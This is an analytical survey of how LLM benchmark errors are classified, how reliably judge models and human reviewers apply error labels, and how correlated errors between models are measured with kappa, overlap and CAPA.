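Researchers use all three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, to test reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on them came from more technical mistakes, such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing elements, and not mainly from faulty reasoning. If this is right, a developer who responds to a low score by trying to improve the model's logic could be working on the wrong problem.

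The 44% depends on what counts as reasoning. The published counts for the three benchmarks cover 2,744 errors. They reproduce the figure if logical reasoning errors, incorrect identification, specification misinterpretation and incomplete reasoning count as reasoning and everything else does not. Other divisions give very different results:

| What counts as reasoning | Errors outside reasoning |
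|---|---|
| The four categories above | 44% |
| The same four, plus computation errors | 22% |
| The same four, plus computation and counting errors | 17% |
| Only logical reasoning errors and incomplete reasoning | 62% |

Computation errors make the largest difference, with 613 cases. The category sounds like slips of arithmetic, but its definition includes "faulty derivations". In one example, a model had to find how many regions nine planes create. It used a formula that holds only when the planes are in general position, which these were not, and got 166 instead of 48. Applying a formula where its conditions fail is bad reasoning by most standards. (The formula gives 130 for nine planes, so the model probably made a second mistake as well, which the single label conceals.)

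Some categories on the other side of the line also mix different kinds of error. One MMLU-Pro question quotes a speech in which Stalin lists Russia's defeats by foreign powers, and asks which later Soviet decision the passage supports. The correct answer is the creation of the Warsaw Pact, but DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present this as an example of specification misinterpretation, a category defined mainly by misunderstood task requirements. The model seems to have followed the task, though, and made a weak historical inference by treating the speech as an argument about technological backwardness instead of military security.

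The underlying observation still has some value. Even under the narrowest of these definitions of a non-reasoning error, about one error in six falls outside reasoning, and many of the miscalculations may be plain slips. But the headline figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a non-reasoning error. Their most useful contribution was publishing the counts for the individual categories, which allows anyone to recalculate the figure with a different definition.

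### A scheme built from people's descriptions

ErrorMap uses a model to read and group failures, whereas people read the failures in *BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 1,000 questions about pages from business and scientific documents, in English and Russian. Each question requires several steps and includes an image of the page, so a model can fail by misreading a chart or by reasoning badly about it.

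The researchers took 150 wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, spread across the subjects and languages. Four members of the team described in their own words what had caused each failure, without a list of categories to choose from. GPT-5.5-Pro clustered the descriptions, and the researchers revised the clusters into five categories:

- picking the wrong place or object in the image, such as a neighbouring element
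- miscounting or wrongly adding up elements
- misreading text, numbers, colours or symbols
- reading the wrong value off a chart
- misunderstanding the task, or making a logical or arithmetical mistake after extracting the information

Four of the five categories concern what the model saw or counted. The fifth combines misunderstood instructions, wrong formulas, bad logic, arithmetic and incomplete answers, which ErrorAtlas divides among at least four categories. ErrorAtlas has no category for pointing to the wrong part of an image. Each scheme is detailed where its source material contained many failures and coarse elsewhere. This is an advantage of drawing categories from the material, but it makes comparing the two schemes nearly meaningless.

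Chubarova and colleagues then applied the categories to 62 of Gemini's wrong answers, allowing more than one label for each. Wrong locations and misread text or visual details together accounted for most of the failures. The researchers chose the 62 to cover varied documents and levels of difficulty, so the shares may not hold for all of Gemini's errors.

On the same benchmark, halving the width and height of the images cut the accuracy of a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 49.6% to 33.0%. This shows that small details matter, but blurring the text would hurt any reader, so it is weak evidence about the causes of Gemini's mistakes at full resolution. A more informative result is that accuracy among the strongest models did not fall steadily as questions required more steps. It probably would have if long chains of reasoning were the main obstacle.

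### Categories for research mathematics

A general label such as "logical reasoning error" lets researchers compare errors in mathematics with errors in medicine, but it gives a mathematician little idea of what to check. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, June 2026) proposed categories for that kind of work alone. It drew on First Proof, a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians who posed the questions had written reports on what was wrong with leading AI models' proofs, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found four patterns in these reports.

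In *citation fabrication*, the model invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution. In *premise smuggling*, it asserts a substantial claim without proof or citation, as if it were common knowledge. In *silent reformulation*, it solves an easier problem and presents the result as an answer to the original. In a *local-to-global gap*, it handles each part of a construction correctly but never checks that the parts fit together.

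An example of the second pattern is a question about whether a probability measure from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it give zero probability to the same events. The correct answer is no, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes. It started its proof by claiming that the original measure is equivalent to a simpler one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions. The rest of the proof followed correctly from it, so a reader who checked only the deductions would have found no error.

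Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested the scheme on eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They confirmed no invented citations, although 6 of the 22 remained unresolved, and found at least one smuggled premise in every proof. This matters for the popular remedy of letting models look up real papers, because checking citations would not catch a false claim made without one.

The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. The eight proofs cover only three questions, and repeated attempts at one question are likely to go wrong in similar ways. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose these questions because the mathematicians had already reported invented citations or unsupported premises there, so finding such premises again is unsurprising. Only one reader judged the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also weaker than the models First Proof tested.

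The category may also be too broad. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built an automatic check that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and uses a judge model to decide whether the claim needs support. It found a smuggled premise in only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had used a real theorem or formula where its conditions fail, without any such phrase. That mistake looks more like the misused formula for nine planes than an unsupported assertion, and it needs a different check.

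Unsupported assertions also occur outside research mathematics. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) already had a category for "unjustified claims", meaning arguments that look plausible but lack proper justification. Categories made for one subject may therefore be worth trying in related subjects.

### The same failure under different schemes

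*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the published research and classifies each failure by the kind of reasoning the task requires and by the kind of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world). The paper also distinguishes three kinds of failure. A *fundamental* failure comes from the way a model is built or trained and appears across many tasks. An *application-specific* limitation affects one area. A *robustness* failure appears when the result changes after a small change to the question that should make no difference.

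Counting shows how far schemes can differ. Song and colleagues treat miscounting as a fundamental failure of formal reasoning and trace it largely to how models are built, including how they split text into tokens. ErrorAtlas classes it as a procedural error, part of the 44% outside reasoning. Schemes also differ on basic arithmetic, which Song and colleagues' survey treats as a fundamental failure but the experts in *MMLU-Pro* kept apart from reasoning. Both views are useful, because multiplication errors matter little to a company that can attach a calculator to its model but do matter to a researcher studying what the model can do by itself.

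Errors caused by missing knowledge are just as hard to categorize. Across MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, fewer than 3% of the errors in ErrorAtlas are factual, whereas the experts attributed 35% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro to missing knowledge. The figures differ partly because Omni-MATH needs few facts. They probably also differ because "incorrect identification", a category with 12% of the errors, covers mislabelled concepts and so may include many gaps in knowledge. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on MMLU-Pro alone, it produced five categories, and GPT-4o's errors were distributed across them much as in the experts' breakdown. The same procedure can therefore make missing knowledge look like a major or minor problem, depending on which datasets supply the categories.

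Song and colleagues often give one failure two labels. For example, they describe a tendency to rely too heavily on information that comes early in a question as both a fundamental failure and a robustness problem. A single wrong answer isn't enough evidence for the second label. Nor is it enough to identify the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. A rater who sees only the failed answer will probably call it a factual error. To recognise the curse, a researcher has to ask the question in both directions and find that the model can answer it in only one.

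## Testing whether the error labels can be trusted

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty tried to measure how often models make a mistake called Compositional Collapse, but showed that the measurement didn't work. In Compositional Collapse, a model notices part of a problem, such as a rate that changes halfway through, and later drops it or badly mishandles it. Twelve models attempted school word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 graded records, including 1,546 failures. Collapse came out as the most common kind of failure in all twelve models.

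The sample is narrower than these totals suggest, though the problem with the labels was more serious. All the records come from 22 problems, which use only eight structures with different numbers filled in, so an oddity in one structure can affect hundreds of records.

### How the order of the tests decides the result

For each category, the judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, either quoted a passage from the answer as evidence or wrote "none". A program then checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and assigned the first one that had evidence. Another category was Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are right and a later step introduces an error that spreads.

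The definitions of Collapse and Drift overlap heavily, because a model that notices a condition and then forgets it has usually got its early steps right and gone wrong later. The judge found evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%), and in 761 of those the categories were Collapse and Drift.

Ten invented failures show what the program does with such cases:

| Evidence found | Failures | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
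|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 3 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Drift only | 1 | Drift | Drift |
| Both | 5 | Collapse | Drift |
| Neither | 1 | Other | Other |
| **Share labelled Collapse** | | **8 of 10** | **3 of 10** |

The answers and the evidence are identical in both columns, but the main problem is Collapse in one and Drift in the other. Much the same happens with Beesetty's real data. Testing Drift before Collapse changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. Three categories had their own tests, which could be run in six possible orders. Depending on the order, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Collapse was the most common category in three of the orders and Drift in the other three.

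You can find this range without running every order. A category's share is largest when its test comes first, because every failure with any evidence for it is counted there, and smallest when its test comes last, because only failures with no evidence for any other category are left. So the judge found some evidence of Collapse in 76.4% of failures, and evidence of Collapse alone in 26.4%. Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was dominant and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of it, which does not depend on the order of the tests. That share ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across models.

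The weakest models had the most overlap, but they don't account for all of it. Among the eight models that got at least 10% of the problems right, 38.7% of failures had evidence for more than one category. Claude Sonnet 5 had the least overlap, at 10.9%, and was the only model whose most common category stayed the same. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or, because it was also the judge, it may have been more decisive about its own answers.

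*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) found the same effect in a very different test, where small models had to use software tools to respond to requests in Polish. The classification program again labelled each failure by the first rule it matched. For the model PLLuM, it labelled 130 of 140 failures as genuine miscalculations. Reversing the order of the rules would have changed 101 of the 140 labels, mostly because the model had also called its tools in the wrong order.

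Overlap can have different causes, and the best remedy depends on the cause. One of Prejzner's other models often wrote a tool's name in the wrong field of its command. The software rejected the command, which counted as a protocol error, and so the tool never ran, which counted as a separate error in tool use. Both errors came from the same defect, so it would make sense to label the defect instead. By contrast, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that skipped a search tool it was supposed to use. The annotations for that step include both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", citing the same evidence, so merging the two categories would probably lose nothing.

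*LLMEval-Fair* (2025) gives each wrong answer one main label. When several apply, it uses whichever comes first in a fixed order: missing subject knowledge, misunderstanding, faulty logic, factual inaccuracy, bad formatting. The stated reason is consistency, and a fixed order does help two raters who see the same evidence choose the same label. But it also makes the share of errors attributed to missing knowledge as large as the evidence allows. High rater agreement won't reveal this, because both raters follow the same rule.

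### Native speakers and the judge model

Beesetty next tested whether people would apply the Collapse label to the same answers as the judge. Native speakers, one for each language, reviewed a sample of 179 answers in total. They saw the question, the reference answer and the model's output, but not the judge's verdict or the name of the category. They first marked the final answer right or wrong. For each wrong answer, they then said whether the model had picked up on an important part of the problem but later left it out or handled it badly.

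The reviewers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on correctness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. They differed on only four answers, all involving cut-off text. In two cases, Beesetty's document preparation had cut off the reviewer's copy before the final answer. In the other two, the model's output had stopped early, and the reviewer gave credit for an answer that the judge could not find.

The reviewers considered 142 of the answers wrong. Their verdicts on Collapse compare with the judge's as follows:

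| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 50.7%. Given how often each used the label, they would have agreed on 45.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.093, which means the judge's label for an answer barely helped predict a native speaker's.

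A value this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that people apply it consistently but the judge applies it differently. Comparing one person with one judge can't show which is true, so Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers independently.

The second reviewers marked 21 answers "unclear". On the other 121, the two sets of reviewers agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.659, but their agreement with the judge was 0.074 and 0.094. This suggests that people could apply the category fairly consistently, and that the judge applied it differently. The 0.659 slightly overstates the reviewers' consistency because it excludes the answers that a reviewer found hardest to classify. Kappa falls to 0.467 if all 21 unclear answers count as Collapse and to 0.650 if none do, but both values are still far above the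 reviewers' agreement with the judge.

Adding a second judge model instead of a second person would have been misleading. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the 121 answers with the original judge's prompt, its agreement with Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.333, but its agreement with the two sets of reviewers was only 0.064 and 0.090. A researcher who compared only the two models would have found weak agreement and might have blamed the category. Another judge, Qwen2.5-32b, erred in the opposite direction, finding Collapse in 13.2% of the answers when the reviewers found it in about 41%.

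### The same model with the reviewers' instructions

The judge and the reviewers had worked from similar definitions, but Beesetty identified four differences in their instructions:

- The judge's definition covered a part of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", and the reviewers' covered only noticing.
- The judge had to look for evidence of every category in every answer, which may encourage a judge to find some. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about answers already judged wrong.
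- The reviewers had an example of Collapse, in which a solver works out a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. The judge had no example.
- The judge had to assess each answer against the reference answer.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' exact instructions and had it label the 142 answers again. On the 106 answers where the model and both reviewers gave a definite label, its agreement with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 agreement between human reviewers. It also stopped overusing the Collapse label, applying it to 44.3% of those answers. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

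This shows that Claude Sonnet 5 could make the distinction. It had made a different one because its instructions asked for it. But because all four differences disappeared together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Both sets of reviewers, and later the model, saw the same clear-cut example. It may have taught them all the same narrow reading of a broader definition, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that they were right about what counts as Collapse. Beesetty suggests repeating the test with a different example or with none. The results also cover only one category of mistake in school mathematics, so they don't show that better instructions would make every unreliable label reliable.

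A judge model's agreement with a person is much easier to interpret when compared with the agreement between two people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, was designed to measure both. The judge model and an expert used the same codebook to label 320 responses, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the earlier labels. For the label recording what happened to the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Even a perfect imitation of one expert would hardly have agreed better with the other, so 0.52 is a better result than it looks in isolation. The codebook seems to be what limits agreement here, and replacing the judge would probably achieve little.

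Some labels are also harder than others for people to agree on. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers examined the same 32 records of AI agents fixing software with a visual interface. Kappa was 0.939 for whether an agent had edited the code before looking at the relevant behaviour, but only 0.240 for whether it had made an implementation error or left the repair incomplete. A reviewer can check the first in the record, but has to interpret the record to judge the second. An average kappa over all the labels would have hidden this difference. The study treats its labels for the stages of failure as exploratory, which seems right.

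### A missing clause in two translations

Beesetty's table also shows that the judge alone marked Collapse in 56 answers, while the reviewer alone marked it in 14. This imbalance suggests a systematic cause, because raters who are merely careless should disagree about equally in both directions, as the two sets of reviewers did (9 answers against 11).

Overall, the judge used the label 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers. Beesetty split the figures by language rather than attributing the gap to a bias of judge models, and found that Bengali, Telugu and Swahili accounted for essentially all of it. Bengali and Telugu appeared in only one round of the test, which consisted of two versions of one problem. The judge used the label 4.18 times as often as the reviewers in that round, and 1.17 times as often everywhere else.

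So Beesetty read the two problems. They were the ones about spotted puppies mentioned earlier. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. There are 900 puppies altogether, and 99 of the others have spots. The reference answer is therefore

$$\frac{702 + 99}{900} = \frac{801}{900} = 89\%$$

The Bengali and Chinese translations say only that each dog has 13 puppies, so the answer there is

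$$\frac{99}{900} = 11\%$$

The typical answer in Bengali was 11%. All twelve models scored zero on this round in both languages, although accuracy in Chinese was 30.6% in the other rounds. The judge also had the translated question, but it was instructed to assess each answer against the reference. By that standard, the models had read about Ibrahim's 702 puppies and then failed to count them as spotted, which looks very much like Collapse. The native speakers mostly thought the models were solving the translated problem as written.

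The fault explains much of the lopsidedness but little of the disagreement. Excluding the whole round raises kappa between the judge and the first reviewers only from 0.093 to 0.180. The two sides then find Collapse at fairly similar rates, 56.5% and 48.2%, but still disagree about which answers show it. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two raters detect the same thing. They may be enough for a rough comparison of rates, but not for choosing examples of a weakness to study or train on.

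An automatic check had missed this fault because deleting "with spots" doesn't change any numbers. Beesetty had compared the numbers in each translation with those in the other versions. This did uncover a faulty Chinese translation of a problem about vacant apartments. The original has eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes, or 40 in total, but the translation makes every apartment vacant, which changes the total to 500.

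Other translated benchmarks have similar faults. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a Danish version of a GSM8K problem that puts a school 3 km away instead of 2 miles. Comparing numbers would catch that error. The paper also gives a Slovenian multiple-choice question in which two different options have become identical. Those options differed only in their words, so someone would have to compare the text to catch the error.

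### Validations that test less than they seem to

Few studies test their labels as thoroughly as Beesetty did. ErrorMap, which derives categories from a judge model's descriptions of failures, comes with several measures of quality, including coverage. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that their categories cover 95.2% of the 7,049 failures analysed, meaning that few failures were unclassifiable or ended up in rare, uninformative categories. Coverage helps find gaps in a list, but even a list with the single category "mistake" would have perfect coverage, and the measure doesn't test whether the labels are right.

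The test of ErrorMap's accuracy consists mostly of easy choices. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a failure and two labels, the one ErrorMap had assigned and another drawn at random from the list. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time, which is the reported accuracy. But the random label is usually clearly wrong. If a model has miscalculated an area, it is easy to choose "computation error" over "inappropriate refusal". Choosing between "computation error" and "logical reasoning error" is harder, and the test seldom requires it.

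A simple calculation shows how much unreliability this test can miss. Suppose that three of the 17 categories fit each failure equally well, and that the judge picks one of the three at random. The alternative label comes from the other 16 categories, of which two also fit. In 14 cases out of 16, the alternative is plainly wrong and the second model prefers the assigned label. In the other two cases it has to guess, and is right half the time. The expected score is

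$$\frac{14}{16} + \frac{2}{16} \times \frac{1}{2} = 93.75\%$$

Two raters who worked this way would agree on only a third of the failures. ErrorMap's labels may be better than this, since the second model must also make mistakes, but a score of 92% doesn't show that they are.

In another test, the second model read the judge's whole analysis of each failure and marked it correct or incorrect. It accepted 91.1% of the analyses. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that checking an explanation is easier than producing one. However, a checker given a plausible explanation may accept it without considering others. For the incomplete solution of $a^3+b^3+c^3=2001$, a checker could reasonably have accepted more than one label.

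In their most informative test, which gets less attention, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, reran the analysis and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45 pairs, the labels shared an idea but one was only part of the other, and in 30 they differed in how specific they were. In the remaining 25, the judge had named a different error. Some of these differences might disappear when the labels are grouped into broad categories. Still, if rewording the instructions changes the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, it makes sense to be cautious about a difference of a few percentage points between two models' error profiles. The researchers acknowledge that error categories are "inherently soft".

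Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, report agreement separately for each label, which is a clear improvement. They gave ten models 660 problems on matrices of three sizes and used Google's Gemini to classify the 1,156 failures. A second call to Gemini then received the model's response, the proposed label and a question designed to test that label. It could confirm the label or correct it. These are the rates of agreement for the five labels that account for 91.5% of failures:

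| Label | 3×3 matrices | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned or fabricated calculation | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Sign error | 100% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Arithmetic error | 82.9% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Misread matrix | 87.5% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Wrong method | 100% | 88.9% | 68.3% |

Agreement falls as the problems grow, probably because errors are harder to find in longer solutions. Overall agreement at 5×5 is still 82.0%, largely because nearly half of the failures at that size carry the label for abandoned or fabricated calculations, where agreement stayed high. Agarwal and colleagues exclude rarer labels from their analysis where agreement drops below 70%. They keep the main labels, although three of the five also drop below 70% at some size.

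The main finding is that models increasingly abandon or invent calculations as matrices grow, with this label rising from 17.0% of failures to 47.1%. This label has the best agreement, so the finding is more reliable than a claim about misread matrices would be. Even so, the second call isn't an independent rater, because it is given the proposed label and comes from the same family of models, so it may make the same mistakes as the first call.

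High agreement can also come from a rule that both calls follow. *LinAlg-Bench* requires the sign-error label whenever the wrong answer has the same magnitude as the right one. If a model copied a matrix with two rows swapped, it would get the correct determinant with the opposite sign. Both calls should then return the sign-error label, even though the model had misread the matrix.

Agarwal and colleagues also labelled 593 responses by hand, independently of the automatic process. The final automatic labels matched theirs in 100% of cases for 3×3 matrices, 96.7% for 4×4 and 89.7% for 5×5. This is much stronger evidence than the second call to Gemini. But the same people had refined the categories and the judge's instructions after studying where the two calls disagreed, so the match mainly shows that the process works as they intended. They give no figure for agreement between two people,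 so we can't tell whether the match fell to 89.7% because the judge was less reliable or because people would also disagree on those cases.

Good agreement between people doesn't validate a judge model either. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, a study of compressed models, two people labelled 300 outputs with a kappa of 0.906. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, then labelled 30,000 outputs. The researchers checked the judge by comparing two of its passes on another 600 outputs, but didn't report how well it matched the two people. The passes agreed on 71.3% of labels overall but on none of the 36 outputs counted under Confidence Snowballing, where an early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning. One of the study's main results is that this category shrank from 15.8% of a small model's wrong answers to almost none after compression. The researchers flag the category as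 less certain, but with no agreement between the passes, the drop could easily come from the judge's labelling.

### A protocol for checking labels

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares rates of failure between models. The following version adds some details from the other studies.

1. **Report how often categories occur together.** The judge should record evidence for each category separately, so that this costs nothing extra. A table of the pairs is more useful than a single total, because it shows which definitions to merge or rewrite. The figures should be separate for each model, as overlap in Beesetty's study ranged from 10.9% to 72.3%.

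2. **Change the order of the tests.** Where a program assigns the final label, this takes one more pass over the existing evidence. If the most common category changes, the report should give the share of failures with any evidence for each category and accept that the shares will add up to more than 100%. A judge that picks a single label directly leaves no such evidence. Researchers can instead run it again with the categories listed in a different order and count how many labels change.

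3. **Have two people and the judge label the same sample under one written instruction.** None of them should see the others' labels, and all should be able to answer "unclear". The sample has to include the difficult cases. Beesetty's first results came from six languages in which the models did relatively well, and there the judge and the reviewers found Collapse at almost the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), so the later gap was invisible. Size matters too. With 121 answers, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.659 ran from 0.51 to 0.79, which is enough to show that people agree far better with each other than with the judge, but not to compare reliability across twelve models. If the two people disagree, the definition needs work. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge's instructions are the first thing to examine. Repeating part of the exercise with a different example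 would test whether the agreement depends on the one they all saw.

4. **Trace one-sided disagreements to their questions.** For each category, researchers should count how often only the judge applies the label and how often only the person does. If one count is much larger, they can split it by question, language and model to see where it comes from. Someone who knows the subject and reads the language then has to check those questions and their reference answers. If a question turns out to be faulty, its failures should leave the error counts, and the kappas need recalculating without it.

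## Measuring how far two models fail together

Error labels describe one model's answers at a time. To find out whether a second model shares a failure, researchers have to compare the two models' rows in the response matrix. They can check whether the models miss the same questions, and whether they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Some measures of agreement cover only one of these and others combine them, and it is seldom clear from a measure's name what it covers.

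An invented example can show how all the measures work. Models V and W answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. V gets 80 right and W gets 70. There are 15 questions that both models miss, and they choose the same wrong option on 12 of them.

| | W right | W wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| V wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

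### Do the models miss the same questions?

V and W are both right on 65 questions and both wrong on 15, so their marks agree on 80% of the questions. Two fairly accurate models would agree on many questions anyway. If V's errors had nothing to do with W's, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the questions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, which makes 62%. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa applied to these figures:

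$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} = 0.47$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced the measure in *Beyond Accuracy* to compare image classifiers with people. A negative value means each model tends to be right where the other is wrong.

To explain what a kappa value like 0.47 means, Klein and colleagues imagine that one model copies some of the other's marks and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of marks copied. If their accuracies differ, the share depends on which model copies. By their formula, V and W would have a kappa of 0.47 if W copied 56% of V's marks, or if V copied 43% of W's.

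Some researchers report the correlation between the models' errors instead. They record a 1 for each question a model misses and a 0 for each question it gets right, then calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists. V and W share 15 misses where unrelated errors would give 6, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09, and the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{0.09}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}} = 0.49$$

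*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, writes kappa as twice the same covariance divided by one minus the expected agreement, which is 0.18 / 0.38 here. Kappa equals the correlation when two models are equally accurate, and is closer to zero otherwise. *Beyond Accuracy* leaves out correlation as a poor measure of agreement. That objection is fair for numerical ratings, since a rater who always marks one point lower than another correlates with them perfectly, but for right-or-wrong marks kappa and correlation differ only in scale.

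A simpler measure is overlap, the number of questions both models miss divided by the number that at least one misses. V and W miss 35 questions between them and share 15, so their overlap is 15/35 = 0.43. Overlap does not correct for chance, so weak models get high values even when their errors are unrelated. This makes the overlaps of 77% to 92% in Rathva's study less striking. Each model failed 11 or 12 of the 15 problems, so unrelated errors would have produced an overlap of about 60%.

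### What the accuracies allow

How often two models fail together depends on their error rates as well as on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact identity, in which $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For V and W, the overlap is 0.06 + 0.49 × 0.183 = 0.15. The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

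The identity shows why models with less correlated errors can still fail together more often. Suppose a developer replaces W with model U, which gets only 60 questions right and shares 16 misses with V. The correlation falls from 0.49 to 0.41, but shared misses rise from 15 to 16 because U makes more errors. Gorbett and colleagues had open models judge true and false claims, and used small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. They found a similar pattern with one type of classifier. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.35 against 0.42), yet pairs from different families were slightly more likely to both accept the same false claim (8.9% of false claims against 8.4%).

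Unequal accuracies also limit how high kappa can go. V misses only 20 questions, so V and W cannot share more than 20 misses, and W must miss at least 10 questions that V gets right. Even if W missed every question that V missed, their marks would agree on only 90% of the questions, and kappa would be (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.74. If they shared no misses at all, it would be −0.32. In general, the share of questions that both models miss lies between these limits:

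$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both wrong}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The limit is much tighter for models further apart in accuracy. Between a model that is 95% accurate and one that is 60% accurate, kappa cannot exceed 0.15, even if the weaker model fails every question that the stronger one fails. Someone who saw only that value would probably conclude that the models have little in common. Kappa is 0 if only one of the models answers everything correctly, and undefined if both do.

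Gorbett and colleagues deal with this by dividing the correlation by the highest value that the error rates allow. For V and W this is 0.49 / 0.76 = 0.64. Dividing kappa by its own maximum also gives 0.64, because both calculations amount to dividing the 9 shared misses beyond chance by the 14 that were possible. I don't expect the adjusted figure to replace kappa, since a large difference in accuracy is a real difference between two models, as Klein and colleagues point out. But a table that compares many pairs should at least give both models' accuracies beside each kappa.

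### Do they give the same wrong answer?

Error consistency counts any two wrong answers to a question as agreement, even if they contradict each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the example of two models that are always wrong but in different ways, and say their error consistency is 1. The formula actually gives 0/0 for that pair, because their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1. But the objection still holds for less extreme pairs such as V and W, whose kappa would be 0.47 whether they chose the same wrong answer on all 15 questions they both missed or on none.

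Unlike error consistency, the same-wrong-answer rate takes into account which wrong answers the models give. It is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer, 12/15 = 0.80 for V and W. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this rate to compare hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The rate excludes every question that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being correct.

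With four options there are three distractors, so two models that chose among them at random would coincide on a third of their shared misses. When questions have different numbers of options, Kim and colleagues average the chance level over the benchmark:

$$\text{chance level} = \sum_k f_k \times \frac{1}{k-1}$$

Here $f_k$ is the share of questions with $k$ options. In one of their datasets, questions have three to ten options and over 80% have ten, which makes the chance level 0.127. Averaging over only the questions both models missed would be more exact, since those may have more or fewer options than the rest of the benchmark.

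The rate also works for questions without options if a program can detect when two wrong answers are the same. If the program treats "7/2" and "3.5" as different answers, the rate is too low. If it stores every missing answer as the same blank value, it counts two cut-off outputs as a shared mistake, and the rate is too high.

### CAPA

Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) combines both kinds of agreement in one kappa-like number. Goel and colleagues designed it to adjust for the models' accuracy and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. It can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options.

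They could not simply apply Cohen's kappa to the letters that the models chose. Kappa would estimate chance agreement from how often each model picks A, B, C or D, and these letters have no fixed meaning, because the options could appear in any order. CAPA estimates chance agreement from accuracy instead. It imagines an independent model that gives the correct option its average probability $a$ and spreads the remaining $1-a$ evenly over the $k-1$ distractors. Two such models would both pick a particular distractor with probability

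$$\frac{1-a_1}{k-1} \times \frac{1-a_2}{k-1}$$

There are $k-1$ distractors on which they could coincide, so the total for wrong answers is $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)/(k-1)$. Adding the chance of both being right gives

$$\text{expected} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2) \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{k-1}$$

If $\pi_1(o)$ and $\pi_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, the observed agreement over $N$ questions is

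$$\text{observed} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{questions}}\;\sum_{\text{options}} \pi_1(o)\,\pi_2(o)$$

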